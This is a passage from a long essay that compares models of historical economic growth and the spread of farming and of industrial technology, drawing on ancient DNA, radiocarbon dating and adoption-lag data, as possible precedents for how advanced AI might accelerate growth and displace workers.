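The 14% is a starting point that evidence about AI could raise. Raising it to 50% would take evidence about six times as likely if the current growth mode were about to end as if it weren't. In 2022 Erdil thought the evidence from AI was far weaker than that, a judgement we can now test against the record since then. He also noted that steady growth is little reassurance. If past transitions are a guide, signs of a new mode would appear less than half a doubling time in advance, which now means less than ten years.

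### Two transitions and the word "phase"

One reader objected to Erdil calling the modes "phases", because the word implies a law that produces one phase after another. The reader argued that we have only two changes to go on, and that they may have had little in common. The reader also pointed out that this forecast extrapolates from two data points, although people call it naive to extrapolate technological trends that have dozens.

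Erdil agreed that the evidence was scant, but replied that every forecast needs a model, including one that growth will continue at its present rate, and that a constant-growth model fits the past much worse than one with occasional jumps. He had used only the number of doublings in each mode and had not claimed that the transitions shared a cause. He also thought there was separate evidence of an abrupt change, since industry also brought falling birth rates and the growth of cities.

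That is a good answer to anyone who thinks constant growth is the safe assumption. It is a weaker defence of counting exactly two ended modes, because the count depends on how we divide the past. Karnofsky considers only the industrial jump undisputed. If foraging and farming were one mode, only one mode has ended, and the exponent in the formula is 1 instead of 2. If we instead accept all four of Hanson's summed modes, including the unnamed one, three have ended.

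| Modes before the present one | Total doublings so far | Chance that the present mode ends within two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging and farming as a single mode | 26.4 | 7% |
| Foraging, farming | 26.4 | 14% |
| Foraging, farming, unnamed mode | 25.7 | 20% |

Errors in the ancient population figures make much less difference. Roodman's series starts with about 125,000 people a million years ago, which gives only five doublings before farming instead of 8.9. Using five doublings raises the 14% to just 16%.

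Erdil became less sure of the division after another reader showed him estimates that Britain's economy grew by about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781. At that rate, the economy would double in a little over a century, which is far too fast for Hanson's farming mode and too slow for his industrial one. Erdil accepted that the estimates were evidence for a smoother acceleration.

### One accelerating curve

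The best-known explanation for such an acceleration comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea once someone has had it. Better ideas let the same land feed more people, who then have still more ideas. Like Hanson, Kremer assumed that for most of history better technology made populations larger rather than richer. He also compared societies that had been cut off from each other to check whether those that started with more people made faster technological progress.

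In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population. Suppose a population of 100 million is growing by 0.1% a year. At 200 million it will grow by 0.2% a year, and at 400 million by 0.4%. The first doubling takes 500 years, the next 250 and the one after that 125. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, the total never exceeds 1,000 years, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

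Roodman uses a more general equation, g = s·y^B, where g is the growth rate of world output, y is its size and s is a constant that sets the overall pace. B sets how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, growth is steady, and if B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in the example. For any B above 0, the curve reaches infinity in finite time. Roodman's full model also allows for depreciation and for random shocks such as epidemics, so it produces a range of possible histories.

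Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, he estimates that B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Shifting the ancient figures up or down by their likely error only moves that date to 2043 or 2050.

Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't think it will. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. It might grow much faster, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if it destroyed something it depends on. He also points out that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. If everything that goes into production, including technology and population, depends on output, standard economic models almost never produce steady growth. Economists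 get steady growth by assuming that something, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate regardless of output.

Still, forecasts from hyperbolas have a poor record. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. When Roodman fitted his own model to DeLong's series up to 2000, the median date for infinity was 2022. Even his preferred estimate implies much faster growth than the economy had in 2019. With a B of 0.55 and infinity 28 years away, the model without shocks gives growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year.

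The model's errors also follow a pattern, with output increasingly above its predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913 and increasingly below them since 1960. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, finds the same recent shortfall in DeLong's data and says that growth has slowed over the last half-century. It suggests population as a possible cause, since people had fewer children when they became rich, and more output no longer led to more people. The growth figures can't settle whether AI systems could replace the missing people in Kremer's feedback, which is a question for economic theory.

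Supporters of the curve can reply that growth has slowed before. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's account of his work for general readers, says earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. That could happen again, but if supporters can treat every slowdown as a pause, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the curve.

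### Garfinkel's critique

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asked whether growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. Everyone agrees that growth sped up around that time, but the two accounts differ over the thousands of years before it. In the hyperbolic account, growth accelerated gradually over that period, while in the main alternative there was one fairly abrupt change at the end.

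Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, found that the figures for those years are mostly too poor to show whether growth was steady. Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel still fitted a version of the growth equation to the population data up to 1700. The confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so he couldn't rule out steady growth. When he gave more weight to data points covering longer periods, B came out above 0, but mainly because of one point, for 10,000 to 5000 BC.

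Adding the modern data produces a clearly positive B, but this is weak evidence for a long acceleration. Garfinkel points out that an imaginary world with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would give the same result. The method detects that growth is faster now than it used to be, which is true on both accounts.

Roodman replied to Garfinkel, who accepted the point, that he had mostly tested whether B was 1, Kremer's figure, even though any B above 0 leads to infinity. Garfinkel's interval rules out 1, but its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55, so the early population data are roughly compatible with both steady growth and a curve much like Roodman's. Roodman also objected that people in the debate rarely said how they were measuring a good fit. He said that almost any curve would fit the data if the allowance for random error were vague enough.

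Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said the critique would be "an important update" for him if it held up, but he changed his mind very little in the end. He argued that separate modes get an unfair advantage because they have more adjustable parameters, with eight in each of Hanson's curves and four in Roodman's model. He thought people took the modes seriously mainly because they had grown up hearing about two revolutions.

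Christiano also explained why the data for the last 2,000 years are so important. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, growth at that rate since 10,000 BC would have increased it about 13,000-fold before AD 1. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and the population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase before AD 1, which is plausible, and the evidence for acceleration disappears. Christiano conceded that the error could easily be that large. The database that Roodman uses for his margins of error puts the uncertainty for AD 1 at 75% either way.

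Garfinkel leans towards an abrupt change, based mostly on differences between agricultural and industrial economies rather than on growth curves. Farmers increased their output mostly by clearing land, adopting new crops and making small improvements through practice. They got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fuel or animal feed. Industrial economies have fossil fuels and organised research. He doubts that one equation with fixed values could describe both, although he admits that this is partly an impression. Christiano replied that a long list of differences points towards gradual change, unless someone can explain why they all arrived together.

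Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, suggested that both sides were reading too much into figures for total output. A single improvement, such as the tractor, raises output a lot at first and then less and less, until every farm that can use one has one. Many such improvements close together look like steady or accelerating growth, and a gap between them looks like stagnation. An improvement noticeably changes total output only if it affects a large part of the economy. Even an astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 would have made little difference to the total, because most people farmed. The same could be true of an AI sector that was growing very quickly but still small.

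Neither side has since had much better figures. The copy of Roodman's paper posted in May 2026 still has the estimates of June 2020, and DeLong described his numbers as guesses in February 2026. The dispute over growth before 1500 therefore seems likely to last until archaeologists can measure ancient populations more reliably. The figures for the years after 1960 are much better, and they fit an industrial mode with a roughly constant growth rate more closely than they fit Roodman's curve.

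### Why the choice matters

If Hanson is right, farming and industry are two events of the same kind, and we can use how much each raised the growth rate, and how long the increase took, as a rough guide to a third. The growth claim then depends on whether AI would be another such event. Even if it would, two events are too few to show how much a third might differ.

If Roodman is right, the two revolutions are periods when growth ran a little ahead of the trend in a single long process, so Erdil's calculation has no separate events to count. But that process has been running for at least 12,000 years, and anything that restored the feedback from output to ideas could bring the acceleration back. AI would not need to resemble farming or industry in any other way. The claim about speed also changes, because each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve has no transition with a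 beginning and an end.

*A note on historical economic growth* argues that either account would make explosive growth this century plausible, though Karnofsky thinks his case would be somewhat weaker with separate modes. Garfinkel doubts the curve, but says that if growth has jumped twice, a natural estimate of the chance that it will jump at least once more is above 50%. Erdil's 14% is compatible with this because it covers only the next two doublings. The figures are also consistent with a suggestion from another participant in the discussion that perhaps there is a limited number of transformative inventions, we made most of them in the past 200 years, and growth will now fade.

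## How farming spread: archaeology and ancient DNA

DNA from ancient skeletons shows that the first farmers in most of Europe were largely descended from migrants rather than local hunters. Estimates of total population can't distinguish between these origins. For most of the twentieth century, archaeologists had to infer the farmers' ancestry from settlements, seeds and pots, which was difficult because a potter could have learned a style from her mother or from a neighbour.

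### The speed of the frontier

A living plant or animal takes in a little radioactive carbon-14 along with ordinary carbon. After it dies, half of its carbon-14 decays in about 5,730 years, so a laboratory can estimate the age of a charred grain or a sheep bone from how much is left. Archaeologists can then plot the date of the earliest farming at each of many sites against the site's distance from the Near East. If farming reached places 1,000 km further away about 1,000 years later, it spread at about 1 km a year.

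Albert Ammerman and Luigi Cavalli-Sforza did this for Europe in 1971 with 53 sites and found an average speed of about 1 km a year. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) did the same with 735 sites and found a speed of 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. In both studies the points lay fairly close to a straight line, so farming crossed Europe at a roughly steady pace. It took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach the north-west. *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions*, which uses 902 dates, finds that the frontier slowed as it neared the Atlantic coast.

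Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza explained the steady pace with a model from biology called the wave of advance. Farmers at the frontier have many children, and some of those children start farms a short distance away, in any direction. The frontier then moves outwards even though nobody is trying to travel far. In the version that Pinhasi and colleagues used, the speed is

v = √(am/T) / (1 + aT/2)

where a is the yearly growth rate of the population at the frontier, m is the average squared distance that people move in a generation, and T is the length of a generation in years. The bottom half of the fraction allows for the years that children spend at home before they move. If the population grows by 3.2% a year, m is 1,550 square kilometres and a generation is 32 years, the frontier moves at about 0.8 km a year. The full range of plausible values gives 0.6 to 1.1 km, close to what the radiocarbon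 dates show.

A population growing by 3.2% a year doubles in about 22 years, compared with 900 years in Hanson's farming mode. That fits the earlier suggestion that the first farmers multiplied faster than later ones while good land was plentiful.

However, the match between the model and the dates doesn't prove that farmers migrated. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) simulated people who move around, have children, compete for food and sometimes teach foragers to farm. The speed of the frontier depended mainly on how far people moved each year. Learning made almost no difference unless it was very common, so it is hard to estimate the amount of imitation from the speed alone. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* repeats one such estimate for Europe, in which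 migration accounts for about 60% of the speed and imitation for 40%. When LaPolice and colleagues added genetic evidence, the contribution of imitation fell to about 0.5%.

### Who Europe's farmers were

DNA can show whether farming spread by migration or imitation because Europe's foragers and the first farmers of Anatolia, now part of Turkey, had lived apart long enough to differ at many points in their genomes. Skeletons from a valley's first farming villages should be genetically more similar to the earlier local foragers if those foragers learned to farm, and to the Anatolian farmers if farmers moved in. Geneticists estimate which mixture of the two ancestries best matches each genome.

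Earlier researchers had to infer the Near Eastern farmers' contribution from the DNA of living Europeans, whose ancestors also include later migrants. Their estimates ranged from about 20% to 65%. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) summarises the much clearer evidence from ancient genomes, which shows that people of Anatolian descent replaced 70–100% of the local ancestry in most of Europe between 6500 and 4000 BC.

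LaPolice and colleagues estimated how often foragers could have learned farming from farmers, given how much ancestry changed. In the genomes of 618 ancient Europeans, farmer ancestry falls by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from the farmers' starting point. Their simulations produced the same slope when the rate of learning was about 0.1% a year, which means that only about one farmer in 1,000 at the frontier converted a forager each year. A model without any learning fits about as well if roughly 98% of matings took place within each group.

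This rate is a fifth of the one used earlier to illustrate how imitation shortens a takeover. In the simulations, that higher rate is enough to stop farmer ancestry from spreading across Europe. A few converts have a large effect because they also have many children at the frontier. Some of those children settle the next valley, where a few more foragers join them, and after enough valleys the farmers have little Anatolian ancestry left.

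In some parts of Europe, the incoming farmers and local foragers lived near each other for thousands of years. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers*, modelled the farmers' migration up the Danube into central Europe and compared the results with 67 high-quality ancient genomes. They found that the two groups mixed more over time in each place and competed only to a limited extent, and estimated that the breeding population of farmers was about five times that of foragers. A genetic model can't show how the two groups treated each other, though, and archaeologists have found massacre sites and mass graves from a later crisis among central Europe's early farmers.

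### Foragers who took up farming

Wherever people invented farming independently, the first farmers were local foragers. In northern China, their descendants seem to have stayed in the region as farming developed. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers*, studied seven people from three sites who lived between 11,000 and 7,300 years ago. The oldest came from Donghulin, near Beijing, where excavators found some of the earliest known charred millet. Chemical traces in the bones suggest that people at Donghulin ate millet only in moderation, while people at the two later sites relied on it much more. People at one later site descended almost entirely from a population like the one at Donghulin, and those at the other got 70–80% of their ancestry from such a population.

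The sample is only seven people, but it suggests that local foragers became millet farmers over more than 3,000 years. Farming later spread by migration in China too, for example when millet farmers moved onto the Tibetan Plateau.

North Africa is a better test of imitation, because farming came from outside. *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* concludes that European migrants brought farming to what is now Morocco about 7,400 years ago, and that local groups quickly adopted it. Further east, migrants had much less effect. In *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*, Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025) sequenced nine people from Tunisia and Algeria. At one Tunisian site, people who lived about 7,000 to 6,300 years ago had roughly 76–92% local forager ancestry. They kept cattle and either sheep or goats but apparently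 grew no crops, and they still ate land snails, as earlier people in the region had. The researchers suggest that fewer farmers came because the land was less suitable for crops.

At the southern edge of Andean farming, too, *Local agricultural transition, crisis and migration in the Southern Andes* reports on 46 people from the Uspallata Valley and finds that local hunter-gatherers were the first to farm there. In southern Africa, dates indicate that the new way of life advanced at 1.4 to 3.3 km a year, well above the European speed. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* infers from this speed that this way of life spread mainly by imitation. The inference is reasonable, because widespread imitation does move a frontier faster, but people who moved further each year could have had the same effect.

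Local ancestry doesn't prove imitation either. *The genomic footprints of migration* points out that geneticists can miss a migration if the newcomers were genetically similar to the locals. And in simulations by LaPolice and colleagues, ancestry often stayed mostly local even though the growth and movement of the farming population accounted for nearly all of the frontier's advance. This uncertainty matters less for the displacement claim, because the foragers' descendants were still on the land, now as farmers, whatever moved the frontier.

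### Less healthy but more numerous

Farming may not have made the people who practised it better off. Early farmers' skeletons often have more tooth decay, more signs of infection and more of the enamel defects that form when a child is hungry or ill than foragers' skeletons do. Farmers ate a narrower diet, and diseases spread more easily among people who lived close together. Early farmers also tended to be short. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights their genes would predict, and reported that, after this adjustment, people from the farming period were nearly 4 cm shorter than earlier foragers. The adjustment is important because most of Europe's farmers came from a different population than its foragers did.

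Disease takes time to mark bones, so someone who dies quickly of an infection may leave a less damaged skeleton than someone who lives with it for years. More damage could therefore mean that more people survived their illnesses, though the difference in height is harder to explain away.

A practice can harm the people who use it and still spread if they have enough children. Suppose a forager woman has five children and three die before they grow up, while a farming woman has eight and five die. The farmer loses more children, and a slightly larger share of them, but three survive rather than two. If every family did the same, the farming population would grow by half each generation while the foraging population stayed the same size.

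In a 2016 study, Abigail Page and colleagues found this pattern among the Agta, a foraging people in the Philippines, some of whom have settled and taken up farming. Settled Agta had more infections and lost more of their children than mobile Agta, but settled women still had more surviving children because they gave birth more often.

Early farmers may never have noticed the disadvantages of farming, which could explain why they didn't go back to foraging. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, in *The Origins of Agriculture as a Natural Experiment in Cultural Evolution*, estimate that people in the Near East took roughly 4,000 years to become almost completely dependent on crops and herds. At that pace, nobody around Jarmo, an early farming village in Iraq, could have known where the changes were leading. A family sowed a little more than its grandparents had because it had a few more people to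 feed. After enough generations, the population was too large to live on wild food.

Greater numbers also helped farmers in a fight. They could still take a valley from taller, healthier neighbours if they outnumbered them five to one.

Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi, two economists, doubt that the first farmers got more food for their work than foragers did. In *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), they argue that farming couldn't have spread without new rules of ownership. Mobile foragers probably shared most of their food, so someone who cleared a field and tended it for months would have had to share the harvest with people who had done nothing, and would have had little reason to farm. Private property would have solved this problem, but it was of little use to foragers, because a herd of wild deer is very hard to fence off. It was therefore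 difficult for either farming or private property to come first.

Bowles and Choi think that farming and private property emerged together in a few places. Everyone can see where a field or a grain store begins and ends, and its owner can defend it with reasonable effort. Groups that respected such ownership did better than others, so farming and private property spread together. Their simulations suggest that the two were unlikely to emerge together, but that this became possible when the climate was stable enough for crops.

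Some foraging societies fit the argument. *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* (Richerson and Boyd, 2001) describes the Shoshoni of the American Great Basin, who gathered scattered plants and let any family use most resources on a first-come, first-served basis. People on the north-west coast fished for salmon, which return to the same rivers every year. Many of their societies had ranks and powerful chiefs, although they lived by hunting and gathering. If foragers in such places already had firm claims to food, the first farmers there may not have needed to create property rights from scratch, though farming's success still depended partly on who owned the harvest.

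### Possible, then unavoidable

People with bodies like ours lived for at least 90,000 years before anyone farmed. Then, within a few thousand years, people in several parts of the world started farming independently. Richerson and colleagues count at least six such regions and argue that climate explains the timing. During the last ice age, the air was dry and held little of the carbon dioxide that plants need, and the weather changed too sharply from one period to the next for anyone to depend on crops. About 11,600 years ago, the climate quickly became warmer and much more stable, and farming became possible over much of the Earth.

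They also argue that once farming was possible, it was unavoidable in the long run, because farmers generally outcompeted foragers. A group that preferred hunting could continue only until its neighbours had multiplied. The process was slow because people needed a long time to improve their crops, their tools and their rules for living together. Population growth didn't hold it back, because people can multiply fast enough to use up any new supply of food.

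Farming started separately six times, which is good evidence that it didn't depend on one brilliant inventor. This supports the view of farming as a heritable practice that spreads when conditions favour it. But it could take a very long time to spread. Much of the land that foragers kept until recent times in Australia and western North America seems suitable for crops.

In the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, people had begun to farm by about 4200 BC but went on hunting, fishing and gathering for more than a thousand years. Olalde and colleagues analysed the genomes of 112 people from the region and found that local foragers supplied roughly half of the ancestry until about 2500 BC. Such a high share lasted some 3,000 years longer there than in most of Europe. Y chromosomes pass from father to son, and all 43 early and middle Neolithic men in the study had ones typical of foragers.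 But of the 71 people whose maternal lines could be compared, 50 had lines from farmers. Women from farming families had apparently joined the foragers and may have brought knowledge of farming with them.

Farming could also fail. In parts of Scandinavia and the Baltic, some people returned to hunting, gathering and fishing. Around 3000 BC, populations fell across much of north-western Europe. Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026), in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, sequenced DNA from 132 people buried in a large stone tomb 50 km north of Paris. People used the tomb around 3200–3100 BC and again, after a gap, until about 2470 BC. The people from the later period had no close relatives among those from the earlier one, and got more than 80% of their ancestry from a population that had spread north from Iberia.

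The cause is uncertain. Unusually many young people died in the earlier period, and the researchers found the bacterium that causes plague in some of the remains. Forest grew back during the gap, which suggests that people had abandoned fields. One tomb can't show what happened everywhere, and the results don't rule out some descent from the earlier group. Still, the people who brought farming back to the area were largely a different population.

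Britain's farmers fared even worse. After 2500 BC, people who used Bell Beaker pottery, and whose ancestors came partly from the lower Rhine and Meuse, replaced at least 90% of the ancestry there. Farming had been established in Britain for some 1,500 years, but this did not protect the descendants of the people who had brought it.

### A harsh precedent

Foragers had very different fates as farming spread, so the displacement claim has no single precedent. In Tunisia, northern China and the Uspallata Valley, most of the first farmers or herders were descended from local foragers. In most of Europe, people who already farmed took over the land, and the foragers' descendants became a minority among them. Calling this the spread of a better idea understates how harsh a precedent it is, because few European foragers shared in farming's success until they or their children joined the newcomers.

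Even so, a 70–100% change in ancestry doesn't mean that the same percentage of foragers died without children. If farmers were five times as numerous as foragers and the two groups simply merged, foragers would have supplied one sixth of the later ancestry, or about 17%. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* reports that the forager share in European farmers of the period was about 20%. The genetic evidence is therefore compatible with farmers outnumbering and absorbing foragers rather than killing them, though it doesn't show that most forager families survived, because the size of a breeding population is only a rough guide to how many people were alive.

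People today could not rely on being absorbed as foragers were. A forager could marry a farmer, and their children could inherit the farm, but nobody can marry into a population of AI systems. Foragers also lasted longest on land that farmers didn't want, such as the Rhine wetlands. The modern equivalent would be work that AI does badly or that customers want a person to do, but there would be little mental work that advanced AI did badly.

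The better precedent depends on who carries the new practice. If people still carry it, most of them are in much the same position as the Tunisian foragers who acquired herds. If AI systems carry it and few people own those systems, most people are closer to the foragers of central Europe.

### Changes too fast to date

The speed at which farming spread is of little use for predicting how fast AI will spread. In the wave-of-advance formula, the speed depends on how quickly people multiply and how far they move in a generation, and neither limits how quickly a company can copy software.

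Archaeologists would also struggle to recognise a transition that took only a few years. Pinhasi and colleagues accepted dates with standard errors of up to 200 years. Olalde and colleagues could date the earliest woman with farmer ancestry in their region only to between 4342 and 4171 BC. If everyone around her had taken up farming within ten years, the dates would look much the same as if the change had taken a century. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem at Jarmo, where people may have moved towards farming steadily, in bursts, or back and forth for generations.

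Bones and seeds can therefore show who got the land, but not how much warning the foragers had, whether they tried to stop the farmers, or which bargains the two groups made and broke. If a transition took only a few years, these details might determine who lost. We have to look for evidence on them in the Industrial Revolution, when people kept written records of wages, prices, protests and laws.

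## How industry spread: the economic record

Industry reached most countries, including Belgium and Japan, by imitation. A few people who knew the machines went abroad, and many more learned from them. Farming, by contrast, spread through much of Europe when farmers from Anatolia moved in and outnumbered the locals. Imitation took a generation in some countries and over a century in others, and written records help explain the difference.

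### How the machines left Britain

During the eighteenth century, the British Parliament tried to keep the new methods at home by banning skilled workers from taking their trades abroad and merchants from exporting textile machinery. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 despite the ban, and by the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. After that, a foreign manufacturer could order a whole mill from Lancashire, along with people to install it.

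Some governments organised the copying themselves. In the 1820s, Prussian officials acquired British machines and let local mechanics study them. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, Japan's new government hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad. In 1872 it opened a silk mill with French machines and a French manager, and women who trained there later taught in other mills.

Japan's effort seems to have worked. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimate that Japan was about as slow as Latin America to adopt steamships, but adopted later nineteenth-century inventions about as early as other countries that are now rich. Its output per person rose from 42% of the average for those countries in 1870 to 26% above the average by 1980.

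Most countries took much longer, partly because the early machines often weren't worth buying. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the first spinning machines paid for themselves in Britain because wages were high and coal was cheap. Where spinners earned far less, a machine saved too little to cover its price until engineers had improved it. A mill also needed mechanics, spare parts, transport and credit. The United States used tariffs to protect its new factories from British competition. A colony such as India couldn't set its own tariffs, though historians disagree about how much difference that made.

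### From a century to a few years

Comin and Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies across 166 countries. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. Few countries recorded when they began to use a technology, so Comin and Hobijn work backwards from later figures. The use of a new technology usually climbs steeply at first and then more gently, so a country where it is still climbing steeply probably started late. They estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, followed by Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. These dates summarise a whole pattern of use, so they can be later than a technology's first appearance in a country. Steamships, for example, had been calling at Japanese ports for decades before 1901.

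The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives average lags in years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Comin and Hobijn | Fink and colleagues |
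|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning machines | 1779 | – | 117 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 78 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 54 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 39 |
| Solar cells | 1954 | – | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | – | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | 2 |

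The estimates are rough. Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of theirs because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. They also had little data on older technologies in poor countries, which probably makes those countries' adoption lags look shorter than they were.

An average lag of 40 or 50 years is a poor guide to AI, because lags vary so much between technologies. In Comin and Hobijn's analysis, differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for only 18%. The lag also shrank by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was about as steep before 1950 as after, so computers didn't start it. If it continued from the internet's eight-year lag, anything invented after about 2002 would have no lag at all, and Comin and Hobijn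 accept that the trend can't go on forever.

Solar cells and electric cars don't follow the trend. Their lags are as long as those of some nineteenth-century inventions, perhaps because both were expensive for decades and people had to manufacture and install a lot of equipment. The two-year lag for 4G comes from counting everyone within range of a network, whether or not they use it. By that measure, an AI service can reach most of the world on the day of its release, since anyone with an internet connection can open it. Getting people to use it for much of their work takes longer.

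Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, whose paper is discussed in Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), find that over two centuries poor countries have come closer to rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. They attribute much of the widening of the income gap in the nineteenth century to late adoption, and its further widening in the twentieth to less intensive use. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as rich countries do, and cars only about 24% as intensively. For 2G, 3G and 4G networks, however, the gap has closed or even reversed.

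This evidence only partly supports the claim that industry spread. Industrial methods did spread from Britain, despite laws against it, and eventually reached nearly every country. But many people waited a century for them and then gained much less than people in the leading countries had.

### Forty years to rewire a factory

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) is the best-known study of slow adoption within a single country. Paul David, an economic historian, wanted to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the 1980s. He compared them with the electric motor, which American manufacturers had owned for decades before it made their factories much more productive.

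*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what factories had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. When a main shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of where the materials needed to go next.

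Manufacturers first used electric motors in about 1883, and at first they changed almost nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement next to the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Manufacturers next adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines. Finally, they adopted unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings, which no longer had to support heavy shafts. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest.

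Electric motors provided about 0.3% of the power for driving factory machinery in 1889, judging by Devine's figures. In 1900 they still provided less than 5%, and only 3% of American homes had electric light, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Motors' share of factory power passed 50% in about 1919 and approached 80% in 1929. Although the share grew more than tenfold between 1889 and 1900, someone who looked only at the 1900 figure might have thought electricity was failing in industry.

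David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, give two main reasons for the delay. One was the price of power, which fell substantially only after about 1914, when large regional power companies replaced many small generators. This change depended on politics as well as engineering, because the companies first had to escape regulation by individual towns.

The other reason was that the old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-powered mill costs $10,000 a year to run and an electric one costs $7,000, and that building either adds $5,000 a year in interest and wear. Someone starting from nothing compares $15,000 with $12,000 and builds the electric mill. But an owner who has already paid for a steam mill compares $10,000 with $12,000 and keeps the old mill until it wears out. Many manufacturers therefore switched to unit drive only when they built new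 plants in the 1920s.

The gains were large when they came. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Productivity growth sped up in nearly every branch of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity may not have been the only cause of the surge in productivity. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than they had been ten years earlier. David and Wright think that employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer, which suited the new factories. So the 40-year delay between the first motors and the surge partly reflects events unrelated to motors, and there is no reason to expect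 the next technology to take as long.

Steam had been slower still. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that it did little for British productivity until after 1830, more than a century after Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine. Kishtainy (2025) explains in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that the industries using steam were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much. He adds that computers raised productivity faster and by more than steam had.

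### The handloom weavers

Some workers lost most of their pay before steam had a visible effect on national economic totals. The usual example is the handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home.

Machines helped weavers at first. The spinning machines of the 1760s and 1770s were complements to weavers, in the sense used earlier. They made yarn cheap, so people bought more cloth and merchants needed more weavers. Many people who had spun yarn at home took up weaving instead.

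The power loom, which came into use about a generation later, was a substitute for handloom weavers. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, one loom could produce more cloth than 10 to 20 of them, and it was too big for a cottage. Handloom weavers in the English cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806, about twice as much as factory workers. By 1820 they earned 99 pence, a fall of 59%, while factory workers still earned about 120. These figures aren't adjusted for prices. In two Lancashire towns, the earnings of weavers' families halved in the five years from 1814.

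The power loom was probably not the only cause of the weavers' decline. Weaving was easy to learn, and after the wars with France ended in 1815, returning soldiers were looking for work in a depressed economy. But as factory owners installed more power looms, the weavers had little chance of recovering.

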